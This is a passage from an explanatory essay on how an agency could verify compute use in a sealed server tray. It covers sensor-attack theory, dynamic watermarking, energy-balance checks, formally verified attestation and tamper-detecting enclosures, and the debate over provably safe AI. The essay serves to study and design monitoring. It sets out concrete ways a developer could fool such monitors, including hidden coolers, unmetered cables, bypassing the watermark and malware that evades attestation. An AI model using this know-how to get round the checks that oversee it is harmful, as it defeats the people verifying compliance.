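The state *x* is everything the verifier wants to know, in this example the block's temperature and the accelerators' power. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and *C* describes how the sensors respond to it. The attack *e* is zero for every honest sensor and can be any size for the compromised ones. The attacker controls the same *s* sensors throughout, an assumption Fawzi and colleagues consider realistic if taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state.

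The verifier can provably recover the state, whatever an attacker who controls *s* sensors does, if and only if the state remains observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed. A state is observable if the readings over time determine it. The number is 2*s* because the attacker can falsify different sensors in different states. Suppose a tray's busy and idle states produce different readings on only 2*s* sensors. The attacker can make half of those sensors show idle readings when the tray is busy, or make the other half show busy readings when it is idle. Both cases produce the same data, so no algorithm can distinguish them.

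Three thermometers on the block satisfy the condition for *s* = 1, because any one of them can determine both temperature and power. Two thermometers and a power meter don't, because the power meter alone can't determine the temperature. The agency could still recover the power in that case, since two states with different power produce different readings on all three sensors. For almost every choice of *A* and *C*, *p* sensors tolerate attacks on ⌈*p*/2 − 1⌉ of them, so five sensors again tolerate two compromised ones.

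Finding the state can take a long time, because the best decoder looks for the smallest set of compromised sensors that would explain the data. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of sensors grows. Checking every subset is easy with five sensors, but fifty sensors have about 10<sup>15</sup> subsets. Fawzi and colleagues also give a fast decoder that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors with discrepancies, but it can fail where the slower decoder succeeds.

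For example, suppose three sensors multiply the same quantity by 10, 1 and 1. The true value is 0, but an attacker makes the first sensor report 10. The slow decoder correctly chooses 0, which conflicts with only one reading. The fast decoder chooses 1, because a value of 1 is off by 1 on each of the other two sensors, a total error of 2, whereas a value of 0 is off by 10 on the first.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a designer can use a suitable local controller to raise the number of attacks a system tolerates to the maximum, without making the system harder to control. But the controller needs sensor readings that the attacker can't alter.

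The theorem also requires the verifier to know *A*, and the model has no noise. If the developer points a fan at the metal block, the block loses more heat than *A* allows for. Every thermometer still shows the correct temperature, but the agency calculates the wrong power.

### Attacks that no monitor can detect

The fan changes the equipment but not the sensors. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) study an attacker who can alter both. They assume the attacker knows exactly how the system works, knows its full state at every moment and has unlimited computing power. An attack is undetectable if the system could produce the same sensor readings in normal operation.

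A monitor that looks at each moment separately can't detect any attack that changes only the physical state, because every state is possible in isolation. A monitor that knows how the system behaves over time is harder to deceive. For a system

$$E\dot x=Ax+Bu,\qquad y=Cx+Du$$

where *u* is the attack, an undetectable attack exists exactly when there are a number *s*, a vector *g* and a nonzero state *x* with

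$$(sE-A)x=Bg,\qquad Cx+Dg=0$$

The first equation means that the attacker can push the system in the direction *x*, and the second means that doing so does not change the readings.

Suppose all the agency's thermometers are on the wall of the case. When the accelerators work harder, they heat up and pass more heat to the wall. If a hidden cooler removes this extra heat from the wall exactly as fast as it arrives, the wall stays at the same temperature and every thermometer reports it correctly. Adding more thermometers to the wall would not help, but putting one on the accelerators would, because the developer would also have to falsify its readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues construct an undetectable attack on a model of a water network, in which the attacker steals water from a reservoir by altering both the flows and the measurements.

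Identifying which components are under attack is harder than detecting an attack. An unidentifiable attack on *k* components exists exactly when an undetectable attack on at most 2*k* components exists. As with Fawzi's 2*s*, the factor of two arises because two different attacks of size *k* can produce the same readings.

Adding a test signal that the developer doesn't know, such as random bursts of heat, won't help the agency expose the hidden cooler if the attack already has no effect on the readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove this for linear systems, where the readings are the sum of the response to the attack and the response to the test. If the response to the attack is zero, it remains zero whatever the test signal is, so the attacker doesn't need to know the signal.

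### Secret test signals

Test signals do work against more limited attackers. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant spin until they broke. Before each attack it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop during the attack. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes a defence against this and much more sophisticated deception. The actuator, the component that controls the system, adds a secret random signal to its normal output and checks whether the signal's effects appear in the reported measurements.

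For the sealed tray, the agency could put a small heater inside the case, on the same supply as the accelerators, and have the sealed processor vary its power randomly around a fixed average. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the accelerators are idle and their average draw is known. Let *e* be the heater's deviation from its average, with a standard deviation of 20 watts, and let *w* be ordinary fluctuations in the tray's power, with a standard deviation of 40 watts. An honest meter reports a deviation of *z* = *e* + *w*. Over many readings, the following two averages should hold:

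$$\overline{(z-e)^2}=40^2=1{,}600,\qquad \overline{z^2}=20^2+40^2=2{,}000$$

Suppose the developer replays an old recording, whose heater pattern is unrelated to the present one. The average of *z*² is still 2,000, but the average of (*z* − *e*)² rises from 1,600 to 2,000 + 400 = 2,400. With 100 honest readings, random variation would typically move this average by only about 230, so at one reading a minute, the agency would probably notice the replay within two hours.

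Both tests are necessary. If a compromised meter measures the true deviation and reports −0.6 times that number, the average of (*z* − *e*)² is the correct 1,600, but the average of *z*² is only 720. If it reports −1 times the true deviation, the average of *z*² is correct, but the average of (*z* − *e*)² is 3,200. The meter can't pass both tests by calculation because it measures only the sum of *e* and *w* and can't determine how much of it came from the heater.

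Satchidanandan and Kumar prove this for systems that change over time. The simplest one they consider is

$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t+w_{t+1}$$

where *u* is the control input, including the secret signal. A sensor that passes both tests can add only a distortion whose average power is zero in the long run. No honest majority is needed, and in the general version the result holds even if all the sensors are compromised and work together. If the system is also stable, the average squared difference between the reported and true states is zero as well.

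An average over infinite time can be zero even if the sensor gave false readings for a week, so a real monitor needs tests over finite periods, which trade faster detection against more false alarms. The theorem also assumes that the actuator is honest, the network is secure, the noise is Gaussian with a known variance, and the system is linear with known behaviour. Satchidanandan and Kumar acknowledge that practical systems are almost never linear.

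This theorem doesn't contradict the one about undetectable attacks because it assumes known behaviour. The compromised sensors can report anything, but the attacker can't change the equipment they measure. The developer, however, can change the equipment in the tray. If he fits a wire that carries four fifths of the current around the meter, the heater's pattern shrinks to a fifth of its proper size in the readings, and the tests detect the bypass. But if he runs a separate cable to the accelerators and leaves the heater on the metered one, the heater's pattern appears at full size and both tests pass, even though the accelerators are drawing nearly 5 kilowatts.

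### Interference inside a sensor

So far a sensor has been either honest or compromised. An attacker can also make an untouched sensor give false readings from outside, for instance with sound, light or radio waves, as laboratories have repeatedly shown. Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), propose a formal model of these attacks. They treat a sensor as a chain of components, such as a transducer, an amplifier, a filter and a converter that turns the signal into numbers. Each component takes the output of the previous one, with some noise:

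$$x_{i+1}=f_i\big(x_i,\; n_i+h_i(a_i)\big)$$

Here *n* is ordinary noise, *a* is the attacker's signal, and *h* describes how that signal enters the component. None of the components checks whether its input is genuine.

The model lets a designer calculate how much interference a sensor can tolerate. Suppose a power meter's transducer produces 1 millivolt per 100 watts and an amplifier multiplies this by 100. A steady 5 millivolts of interference changes the reading by 500 watts if it enters before the amplifier, but by only 5 watts if it enters after. To keep the error below 50 watts, the value of ε used earlier for the tray, the designer must keep interference at the amplifier's input below half a millivolt.

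Radio waves can shift a sensor's reading by a constant amount even though they oscillate. A later survey by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), also titled *SoK*, explains how. An amplifier can turn a rapidly oscillating signal into a steady offset. A converter that samples 1,000 times a second also records a 1,000-hertz wave as a constant, because it samples the wave at the same point in each cycle. Filters should remove such waves first, but a strong one can get through.

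Yan and colleagues can describe many attacks with a model in which each attack is a chain of five or fewer steps, and a designer can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. They hope the model will also help predict new attacks. The model describes attacks but doesn't prove that a particular sensor is secure. They assume that the attacker can't open the sensor or alter its digital output. They also leave out attacks that change the quantity being measured, such as heating a thermometer with a hairdryer, because the thermometer then correctly measures the temperature around it. The developer could do all of these things to a meter in his own building.

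Xiao and colleagues extend this approach by sorting attack signals into seven physical types, such as acoustic, optical and thermal. Their table of 49 conversions between types shows how a signal might reach the sensor's electrical output, perhaps through several steps. One attack uses a laser to heat part of a microphone, making that part move and produce an electrical signal. The table makes the search for weaknesses more systematic, but each type of signal can still have any strength, frequency and waveform. The survey also excludes sensors designed to detect tampering, so it doesn't cover the ones that guard the tray's case.

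No signature can prove that a sensor's reading matches the physical quantity it is meant to measure. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen observe in *Taxonomy and challenges of out-of-band signal injection attacks and defenses* that the conversion from a physical quantity to an analog signal "fundamentally cannot be authenticated".

### Using physical laws to compare different sensors

Sensors that measure different quantities can still check one another if a physical law connects the quantities. Nearly all the electrical power that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Suppose a rack draws 120 kilowatts and 2 kilograms of water flow through it each second to cool it. Warming a kilogram of water by 1 kelvin takes about 4,186 joules, so the water should warm by

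$$\Delta T=\frac{120{,}000}{2\times 4{,}186}\approx 14.3\ \text{K}$$

If the developer falsifies the power meter to show 40 kilowatts, the expected warming falls to 4.8 K, which doesn't match the thermometer readings. To hide the mismatch, he has to falsify another sensor, for instance by making the flow meter show 0.67 kilograms a second. The equation connects four sensors: the power meter, the flow meter and the thermometers at the water's inlet and outlet. It can be used to detect a large error in any one of them, but not to identify which one is wrong.

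Measurement errors can hide small amounts of cheating. Suppose the flow meter is accurate to 2% and each thermometer to 0.1 K. The measured temperature rise could be off by 0.2 K, or 1.4%, and the calculated heat by about 3.4%, or 4 kilowatts. Three of the accelerators in the tray example draw 3.6 kilowatts at full load, so the developer could hide them within this error.

He could also leave every sensor uncompromised and bring in 80 kilowatts through an unmetered cable. The outlet thermometer would detect the extra heat if it went into the measured water, so he would need a second cooling system to carry it away. The meters would then correctly show 40 kilowatts entering and 40 kilowatts leaving. This is another of the undetectable attacks that Pasqualetti's group describe, and the agency can prevent it only by checking every cable, pipe and air duct that enters the rack.

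Storing the heat would not work for long. A week at 80 kilowatts produces enough heat to warm about 580 tonnes of water by 20 K, so the heat has to leave the rack somewhere. Conservation of energy applies even to attacks nobody has thought of, so this check comes closer to the guarantee Tegmark and Omohundro want than any list of known attacks does. But it only measures how much energy the rack uses, and only if the agency has found every route by which energy enters or leaves.

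### When sensors share a weakness

Adding sensors helps most when they fail independently. Suppose three sensors guard the same tray and an attacker has a 1% chance of defeating each one. If these chances are independent, he defeats all three with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. Now add a 0.1% chance that the sensors share a weakness, such as a flaw in their software, that lets him defeat them all at once. The probability becomes

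$$0.001+0.999\times 0.01^3\approx 0.001001$$

or about one in a thousand. A fourth sensor of the same kind would lower the second term to one in 100 million but hardly change the total. Halving the chance of a shared weakness would almost halve it.

Voting has the same problem. Interval fusion with five meters and *f* = 2 can fail if at least three meters are compromised. If each meter independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the probability of this is about one in 100,000. The same shared weakness would raise it to about one in a thousand.

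Using different kinds of sensors should reduce the shared risk, since a trick that fools a thermometer may not affect a flow meter. But Yan and colleagues point out that very different sensors often use similar amplifiers and filters. The sensors may also share a power supply, a processor or the technician who installs them. Xiao and colleagues conclude that combining several sensors can't fully defend against the physical attacks they surveyed. The 0.1% is also much harder to estimate than the rate at which individual meters break down. Engineers can estimate that rate by counting past breakdowns, but the records won't include a shared weakness that nobody has found yet.

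## Machine-checked proofs of security hardware and the dispute over their reach

The insecure scheme by Obana and Araki mentioned earlier came with an incorrect proof of security. Machine-checking a proof can catch this kind of mistake, because a program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. But the program can't verify that the axioms are true of a particular device, such as the processor in the sealed tray.

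### Comparing a design with an ideal

Engineers mostly use model checking and theorem proving. In model checking, they describe a design as a finite set of states with permitted moves between them, and a program searches every reachable state for one that breaks a rule. In theorem proving, a program helps them derive the rule from axioms, which can work even when there are far too many states to search.

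In *Specifying and Verifying Hardware for Tamper-Resistant Software*, Lie, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) used model checking on a processor architecture meant to protect a program from the machine's operating system. They compared an ideal model, which contains only the actions available to a single user's program, with a model that also contains the actions of a hostile operating system. They count it as tampering if the system can reach a state in which the two models are inconsistent.

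With this definition, the designer doesn't have to list every bad outcome, because any departure from the ideal counts as one. The search found a replay attack, which is like copying an idle night's record over a busy one. Lie's group then verified their fix. They also verified that the architecture needs all of its actions, and worked out what the operating system must do for programs to keep making progress.

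The designer still has to list what the operating system can do. That list is a tampering family, and a program can't check that the list is complete.

### One attestation, step by step

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018) present VRASED in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*. They believe it was the first remote attestation design with a formal proof. They built it for very simple devices such as the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory. An AI accelerator is much more complicated, but the small processor that signs the tray's readings could be a chip of this kind.

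An attestation has four steps:

1. The agency sends the processor a challenge, which is a number it hasn't used before.
2. The processor measures itself by computing a keyed fingerprint of the challenge and the contents of its memory.
3. The processor sends the fingerprint to the agency.
4. The agency works out which fingerprint the approved software would have produced, and compares the two.

In simplified form, the fingerprint is

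$$H=\mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{challenge},\ \text{memory})$$

HMAC is a standard function that computes a short string, or fingerprint, from a secret key *K* and a message. Anyone without the key has practically no chance of guessing the right fingerprint. The challenge is new each time, so the developer can't reuse an old one.

HMAC uses the same key at both ends, so the agency could have computed any fingerprint itself. The agency can therefore rely on the fingerprint, but can't use it to prove to a third country that the developer cheated. That would take a signature made with a private key that only the tray holds.

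Some attestation schemes rely on timing instead of a protected key, on the assumption that a compromised device will take longer to produce the right answer. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues note that this fails if a more powerful computer helps the device. The sealed tray needs a protected key because it sits in a building full of powerful computers that could help it.

### What the proof of VRASED covers

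VRASED consists of software that computes the fingerprint and a small hardware module that guards the key and makes sure the software runs undisturbed. The adversary may control all the other software on the device, as well as the components that can write to memory without going through the processor.

The module enforces rules about what may happen over time. A simplified rule for protecting the key might be

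$$\mathbf{G}\big[(\text{read}\,\wedge\,\text{address}\in\text{key}\,\wedge\,\text{PC}\notin\text{attestation code})\rightarrow\text{reset}\big]$$

PC is the program counter, which holds the address of the instruction the processor is executing. **G** means "at every moment from now on". If any instruction outside the attestation code tries to read the key, the processor must reset.

A model checker can't search all the states of even this small device. Its sixty-four kilobytes of memory can be in any of 2<sup>524,288</sup> states, a number with about 158,000 digits. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues therefore split the hardware module into small machines with very few states each, and checked each machine's rule with the model checker NuSMV. They computed the fingerprint with an existing implementation of HMAC that other researchers had verified in F\*, a language for writing programs together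 with their proofs. They then used a theorem prover to show that the rules together imply security for the whole scheme.

The work exposed flaws in earlier designs. The designers of SMART had assumed that the instruction to disable interrupts, which make the processor drop what it is doing and run other code, takes effect at once. During the short delay before it took effect, an attacker could get at the secret key. Another design, Trustlite, was vulnerable to malware that can run during the measurement. Such malware can wait in the second half of memory while the processor reads the first half, then copy itself into the first half and delete the original before the processor reads the second half. VRASED prevents this by making the measurement impossible to interrupt.

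The proof has seven axioms, five of which concern the processor. For example, the program counter must always hold the address of the current instruction, and the signals that report memory access must be correct. The other two concern the compiler, which translates the verified code into instructions for the chip. In 2018 nobody had a verified compiler for processors this small, so De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues had to assume that the ordinary compiler preserves the code's meaning.

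VRASED excludes physical attacks. It assumes that an attacker can't alter the permanent memory, induce faults in the hardware or extract secrets by measuring the chip at close range, and it suggests standard tamper resistance against anyone who could. This assumption is reasonable for a cheap sensor that hackers attack over the internet, but the developer has the tray in his own building. If he gets through the case and makes the processor skip an instruction, he can make the proof's axioms false. The proof then guarantees nothing, so the agency would need a good enclosure as well as VRASED.

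### Between measurement and use

Even if every axiom is true, the fingerprint describes the memory only during the measurement. Suppose the agency sends a challenge once an hour and the measurement takes one second. Malware could run for the other 3,599 seconds if it can leave the measured memory in time and return afterwards. Challenges at random times don't help much if the malware handles incoming messages, because it can delete itself when the challenge arrives, let the honest measurement run, and come back later from another machine.

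The developer could also cheat after step 4. Even if the agency has just approved the software, the tray keeps producing readings until the next challenge, and the fingerprint does not show which software produced them.

*Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) describes how a device using VRASED can require each challenge to carry proof that it came from the verifier and to have a higher value than the last one. This stops outsiders from replaying old challenges or keeping the device busy with false ones, but malware already on the device can still detect a genuine challenge when it arrives.

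Checking software before it can run is more useful. In *CASU* (2022), a device receives new software together with an authentication token. The device uses VRASED to compute the software's fingerprint, and installs the software only if the fingerprint matches the token. If there is no other way to change the program memory, the result of the check is still valid an hour later. However, approved software may contain bugs that an attacker can exploit.

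When one program inspects another, the order of the inspections also matters. Suppose a small checking program in the tray inspects the power meter's software, which then inspects the accelerators. An attacker who wants to hide something on the accelerators has to corrupt the meter's software between the two inspections, an interval that designers can shorten but not remove. If the order were reversed, the attacker could corrupt the meter's software days in advance, let it give a false report on the accelerators, and restore it before the checker inspected it.

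### Who can alter the evidence

The result of a measurement can also change on its way to the agency. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2023) analyses this problem using Copland, a language for describing attestations in which several components measure one another. The researchers formalised all their definitions and results in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs.

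In their first example, a virus checker *vc* scans a system *sys*, and a more trusted program *vcm* inspects the virus checker beforehand. *vcm* runs in a protected part of the computer, *ks*, while the other two run in the ordinary part, *us*. The Copland description is

$$@_{ks}\,[\,vcm\ us\ vc \;\to\; @_{us}\,[\,vc\ us\ sys\,]\,]$$

At *ks*, *vcm* measures the virus checker, *vc*, and passes the result to *us*, where *vc* measures *sys* and adds its own result. The order is right, but the description has a serious mistake, because the only copy of the evidence against *vc* passes through *vc* itself. If an attacker has corrupted *vc*, it can replace that evidence with a clean result.

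One remedy is to send a second copy by another route, here through a program that keeps an inventory of the device. To alter both copies, the attacker must also corrupt the inventory program or a later component that handles its output. This helps only if that additional target is hard to corrupt.

Signing the evidence works better. The researchers assume that every component in a place can use that place's signing key, and that no component elsewhere can. They then calculate a tamper set, the set of places where someone could alter a piece of evidence unnoticed. It starts as the set of all places. Each time a place *p* signs the evidence, the set shrinks:

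$$T_{\text{new}}=\{p\}\cap T_{\text{old}}$$

In the first example nobody signs, so *us* remains in the set and the virus checker can alter the result. If *ks* signs the result before passing it on, the set shrinks to {*ks*}, and the virus checker can no longer alter the result without invalidating the signature.

The Tamper Opportunities Problem is to find every event in an attestation at which such tampering is possible. The paper solves it with an algorithm that follows every path the evidence can take. A second algorithm finds the smallest combinations of events at which an attacker could alter every copy that reaches the verifier.

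One theorem shows that, in any design, an attacker always has some way to tamper unless the verifier itself takes the last measurement. This is because the evidence has to pass through at least one step in the place where the measurement was made before a signature made there can protect it. However, the researchers give a procedure that adds signatures to any Copland description so that tampering is possible only in that place.

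For the tray, the agency therefore has to trust everything that shares a signing key with the measuring program. It has to trust little else if the program and its key are alone on a small processor, but if they share a large operating system with the developer's software, adding signatures won't help.

This analysis doesn't cover the timing problem. Copland can specify that one measurement must finish before another begins, or let the two run in parallel, but the data flows the same way in both cases, so the tamper sets don't change. The analysis also excludes the case where a corrupted component produces a false result in the first place, which earlier work on Copland considered. An agency would therefore have to analyse the order of measurements separately.

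### The argument from completeness

Tegmark and Omohundro base their case for proof on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property cannot be proved, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

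This is right for a formal model of a computer. If the axioms describe a finite machine completely, one could in principle search every state it can reach. If no state breaks the rule, the search is itself a proof. Otherwise, the search finds a state that does. This reasoning depends on the machine having finitely many states. In a model with an unlimited clock, a property can hold at every ordinary moment and still lack a proof, because the axioms may also allow strange structures containing moments later than every ordinary number, where the property can fail.

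The theorem concerns whether a proof exists, so a property may have a proof that nobody has found. A proof may also be far too long to write down, as a full search of VRASED's memory would be.

The argument is much weaker for a physical device. Suppose the agency wants to prove that the tray erases its key before any intruder can read it, and uses two axioms:

$$\text{inside}\rightarrow\text{broken},\qquad \text{broken}\rightarrow\text{erased}$$

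The first means anyone who gets inside the case breaks a wire of the mesh. The second means a broken wire makes the processor erase the key in time. Together they imply that the key is gone if an intruder is inside, which is the property the agency wants.

Without the first axiom, the property cannot be proved, and the completeness theorem guarantees a model in which it fails. In one such model, *inside* is true while *broken* and *erased* are false. This is only an assignment of truth values, and does not show that anyone can get through this particular mesh without breaking a wire. That depends on the spacing of the wires and the width of the drill. If the mesh is good enough, the tray is safe even though the agency has no proof.

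The agency can recover its proof by restoring the axiom, even if nobody has touched the mesh. If the mesh is too coarse, the tray is unsafe even though the proof is valid. So a missing proof may mean only that the description is incomplete, and a proof based on a wrong description doesn't show that the tray is safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro prefer proof to evidence because an adversary can manufacture or manipulate evidence. In their view, people can absolutely trust only information that comes from mathematical proof. But the agency has only evidence to support the first axiom, for instance from engineers who tried to drill through similar meshes, and the proof's conclusion can't be more certain than that evidence.

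They acknowledge part of this difficulty in their own list of research problems. They note that a classical or quantum computation can approximate any physical system, and call bounding the approximation's errors a key challenge. They also cite an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the digital design would still be valid, since the capacitor isn't in the design.

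### Dickson's objections and the replies

In August 2024, Omohundro replied to a critique by Andrew Dickson, who argued that formal verification won't give strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term. Dickson does not dispute its value for software. His example is the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a checking tool to rule out errors in the system's design, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about a defective transistor in the computer. An analysis he cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software.

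Most of Dickson's argument concerns much harder cases than a sealed tray, such as proving that a piece of DNA can't harm anyone, which he thinks would require simulating human bodies. Three of his objections also apply to the tray.

The first objection is that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is at best a proof about an approximation, valid for a short time. Omohundro answers that physicists already have a complete theory of everything at everyday energies, and that engineers have precise models based on it. A proof also doesn't have to simulate a system moment by moment. For example, one can prove from the equation of a mass on a spring that the system's energy stays constant, which limits its motion arbitrarily far into the future.

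The spring example is a good answer to the claim about short periods, and the heat balance of a server rack works in a similar way. The appeal to fundamental physics is less convincing. Engineers measure the strength of a mesh instead of deriving it from particle physics, and their measurements apply to the conditions they tested. The proof about the spring also doesn't hold for a real spring, which loses energy to friction that the equation leaves out.

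Omohundro himself gives one of the best examples of the problem, an attack called Rowhammer. Engineers build models in layers, each resting on the one below, so a chip designer can think about ones and zeros and ignore the electrical behaviour of the materials. In Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until nearby bits flip. Every operation the program performs is allowed in the digital model, but that model no longer describes the chip. Omohundro concludes that engineers need a formal model of the electrical layer too. That would deal with Rowhammer, but the new model would rest on assumptions about a still deeper layer. He acknowledges this dependence in the case of steel beams, where an adversary who can alter how a factory makes them can invalidate a mechanical engineer's calculations.

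Dickson's second objection concerns initial conditions. A proof about what the tray will do has to start from what was in it when the inspectors closed the lid, and collecting such data is often the hardest part of building a model. Tegmark and Omohundro propose provably protected manufacturing, records of where each part has been since it was made, and hardware that is easy to inspect. These measures should help, but each would need its own proof, which would also depend on initial conditions.

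His third objection is that nobody can tell from a proof whether it describes the machine in front of them. Checking would take detailed designs and repeated physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. He is clearly right that inspections are needed, but the agency was never going to rely on a proof alone. A proof can still reduce the inspectors' work. If it shows that security depends only on the mesh, the key and one small processor, they can concentrate on those.

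*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists projects that might make such proofs practical, including tamper-evident sensors and formal models of mechanical engineering. In the discussion below it, Omohundro explains that a formal security claim is always relative to a specified class of attackers. For the most important infrastructure, that class would include any agent that obeys the laws of physics, which is the stronger of the two standards in the 2023 paper.

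*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by a larger group, sets out a broader approach. The approach requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. It allows guarantees of different strengths, including upper limits on the probability of harm, so it doesn't require a failure rate of zero. The group concedes in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would be insufficient, because safety also depends on initial conditions.

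Dickson replied that against determined adversaries, only guarantees very close to certainty would be interesting. That may be true of a machine that could make a deadly virus, where one failure is enough to cause a disaster. It isn't always true of tamper detection, because even sensors that miss half of all break-ins can expose large-scale cheating if their misses are independent. In that case, a proof that the miss rate is below one half would be valuable.

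### What cheaper proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the creation of verified software into four steps: discovering the algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. They want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI assisting, and expect AI to take over the last two steps.

They had good reasons to expect progress on proofs. Finding a proof is a search problem, and it is easy to tell when the search has succeeded. A checker for one widely used proof system takes only 300 lines of code. Breaking a proof into parts also makes the search shorter. A single search might have to go through 2<sup>40</sup> candidates, or about a trillion, while two searches for half the proof, with 2<sup>20</sup> candidates each, go through only about two million in total. In 2023 they wrote that AI didn't yet have all the abilities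 they needed. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs far more readily, and people can accept such a proof without trusting the system that wrote it, because a separate program checks it.

Further proofs could make a real difference to designs like VRASED. Its two axioms about the compiler are mathematical statements about a program, so a verified compiler would turn them into theorems. The five axioms about the processor could be proved from a detailed description of its circuits. Each proof would replace an assumption with one closer to the physical chip. No amount of computing can prove the final assumption, that the factory built the circuits as described and nobody has interfered with them since.

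A bad specification is also more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce. Suppose someone adds a third axiom to the model of the tray, stating that the mesh never breaks. Since anyone who gets inside breaks a wire, it follows that nobody ever gets inside. It is then provable that the tray erases its key in time for every intruder, because the model has no intruders. A proof checker would accept this proof, and an AI system that searches for any valid proof could find it at once. A person would have to notice that it is useless.

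Specifications and physical models show less sign of progress. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* with experience in cryptography pointed out that cryptographers took decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than the ones Goldhaber and Omohundro want to formalise. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, supports the research but expects both the world model and the specification to cause problems that are fatal in practice.

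One of the proposed projects would test this on a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked, which is much simpler than a server tray. A burglar can open many front doors by inserting a "bump key", a key with its cuts filed down, and tapping it with a mallet. Omohundro suggests separating the part of the lock that senses the key's shape from the part that checks it, so that a burglar can't learn anything about the right key from the part he can reach.

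Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and bet $10,000 against $1,000 that it wouldn't work. He wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has formally verified a design and made at least three copies of it. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and lock-pickers can study it in advance. If the lock exists by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it.

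Even "pick" was hard to define. One participant asked whether a custom-made device that does something surprising but non-destructive would count. Another replied that any definition would have holes nobody had anticipated, and that finding a good definition was a large part of the problem.

The person who took the bet, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, later put his chance of winning below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital security to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI assistance alone might achieve. His estimate is evidence that few people are doing this work, but not that it can't be done.

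## Laboratory tests of enclosures that detect intrusion

The proof about the sealed tray relied on the axiom that anyone who gets inside the case breaks a wire in the mesh. Engineers have tested such assumptions by attacking real enclosures.

### The conductive mesh

A conductive mesh is a sheet of fine metal tracks that run back and forth. A circuit inside the case passes a current through the tracks and treats a break as an attack.

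If the tracks and gaps all have the same width, *w*, a drill narrower than *w* may pass through a gap without touching a track, but a drill of width 3*w* always severs at least one. In the worst case, one edge of the drill falls just inside a track and leaves a sliver of it intact, but the drill is still wide enough to cut completely through the next track. With tracks and gaps of 0.1 mm, every hole at least 0.3 mm wide severs a track.

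Immler, Obermaier and colleagues describe two certified products in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. IBM's 4765 cryptographic processor has an envelope with four layers of tracks, at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer. A module from HP Atalla has tracks and gaps of 1 mm, so a drill slightly thinner than 1 mm could pass between the tracks. Both products reached level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of the current standard. HP also sold a level 3 version of its module, and the only apparent difference was that the level 4 version erased its keys outside a certain temperature range.

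Both products use batteries to power their monitoring, and the keys are lost if the power runs out. The maker has to switch the monitoring on at the factory and ship the module while it is running, typically in an insulated box with gel packs, because heat and vibration can cause false alarms. IBM specifies its module for use only between 10 and 35 °C, a narrow range for anything near a hot accelerator.

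### A cover that contains the key

Immler's group built a cover that needs no battery. It is a flexible circuit board 14 cm square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick, with 16 electrodes on one layer crossing 16 on another. Each of the 256 crossings acts as a capacitor of about 50 picofarads. Manufacturing variations make the capacitances differ slightly from one crossing to the next and from one cover to another, so the cover is a PUF.

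The differences are tiny, so the circuit measures them directly. It drives two neighbouring electrodes with opposite voltages, *V* and −*V*, that oscillate at frequency ω, and measures the current in an electrode that crosses both:

$$I=j\omega V\,C-j\omega V\,(C+\Delta C)=-j\omega V\,\Delta C$$

Here *j* stands for a quarter-cycle shift. The capacitance *C* that the two crossings share cancels out, leaving only the difference, Δ*C*. The cover gives 128 such differences, typically 30 femtofarads in size, which is less than a thousandth of the capacitance at each crossing.

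The processor converts each difference into one of 40 symbols by dividing the range of possible readings into intervals 500 units wide, where a unit is about 13 millionths of a picofarad. At the factory, it stores how far each reading lies from the centre of its interval. For example, a reading of 1,340 falls in the interval from 1,000 to 1,500, whose centre is 1,250, so the processor stores an offset of 90. If the reading on a warm day is 1,560, subtracting 90 gives 1,470, which is still in the original interval. The device can therefore correct for a change of up to 250 units in either direction.

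Larger changes produce wrong symbols, which an error-correcting code can repair if there are only a few of them. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, use a method called fuzzy commitment for this. At the factory, the device draws a random secret and encodes it as a codeword *C* (no longer a capacitance). If *X* is the list of symbols from the cover, the device stores

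$$W=C-X$$

with the subtraction done symbol by symbol in modular arithmetic. Every time it starts up, it measures the cover again, gets a list *X*′, and computes

$$W+X'=C+(X'-X)$$

Each changed symbol is now an error in the codeword. If there are few errors, the decoder recovers *C* and the secret, which unlocks the device's other keys. If a drill has changed too many symbols, decoding fails and the data stays encrypted.

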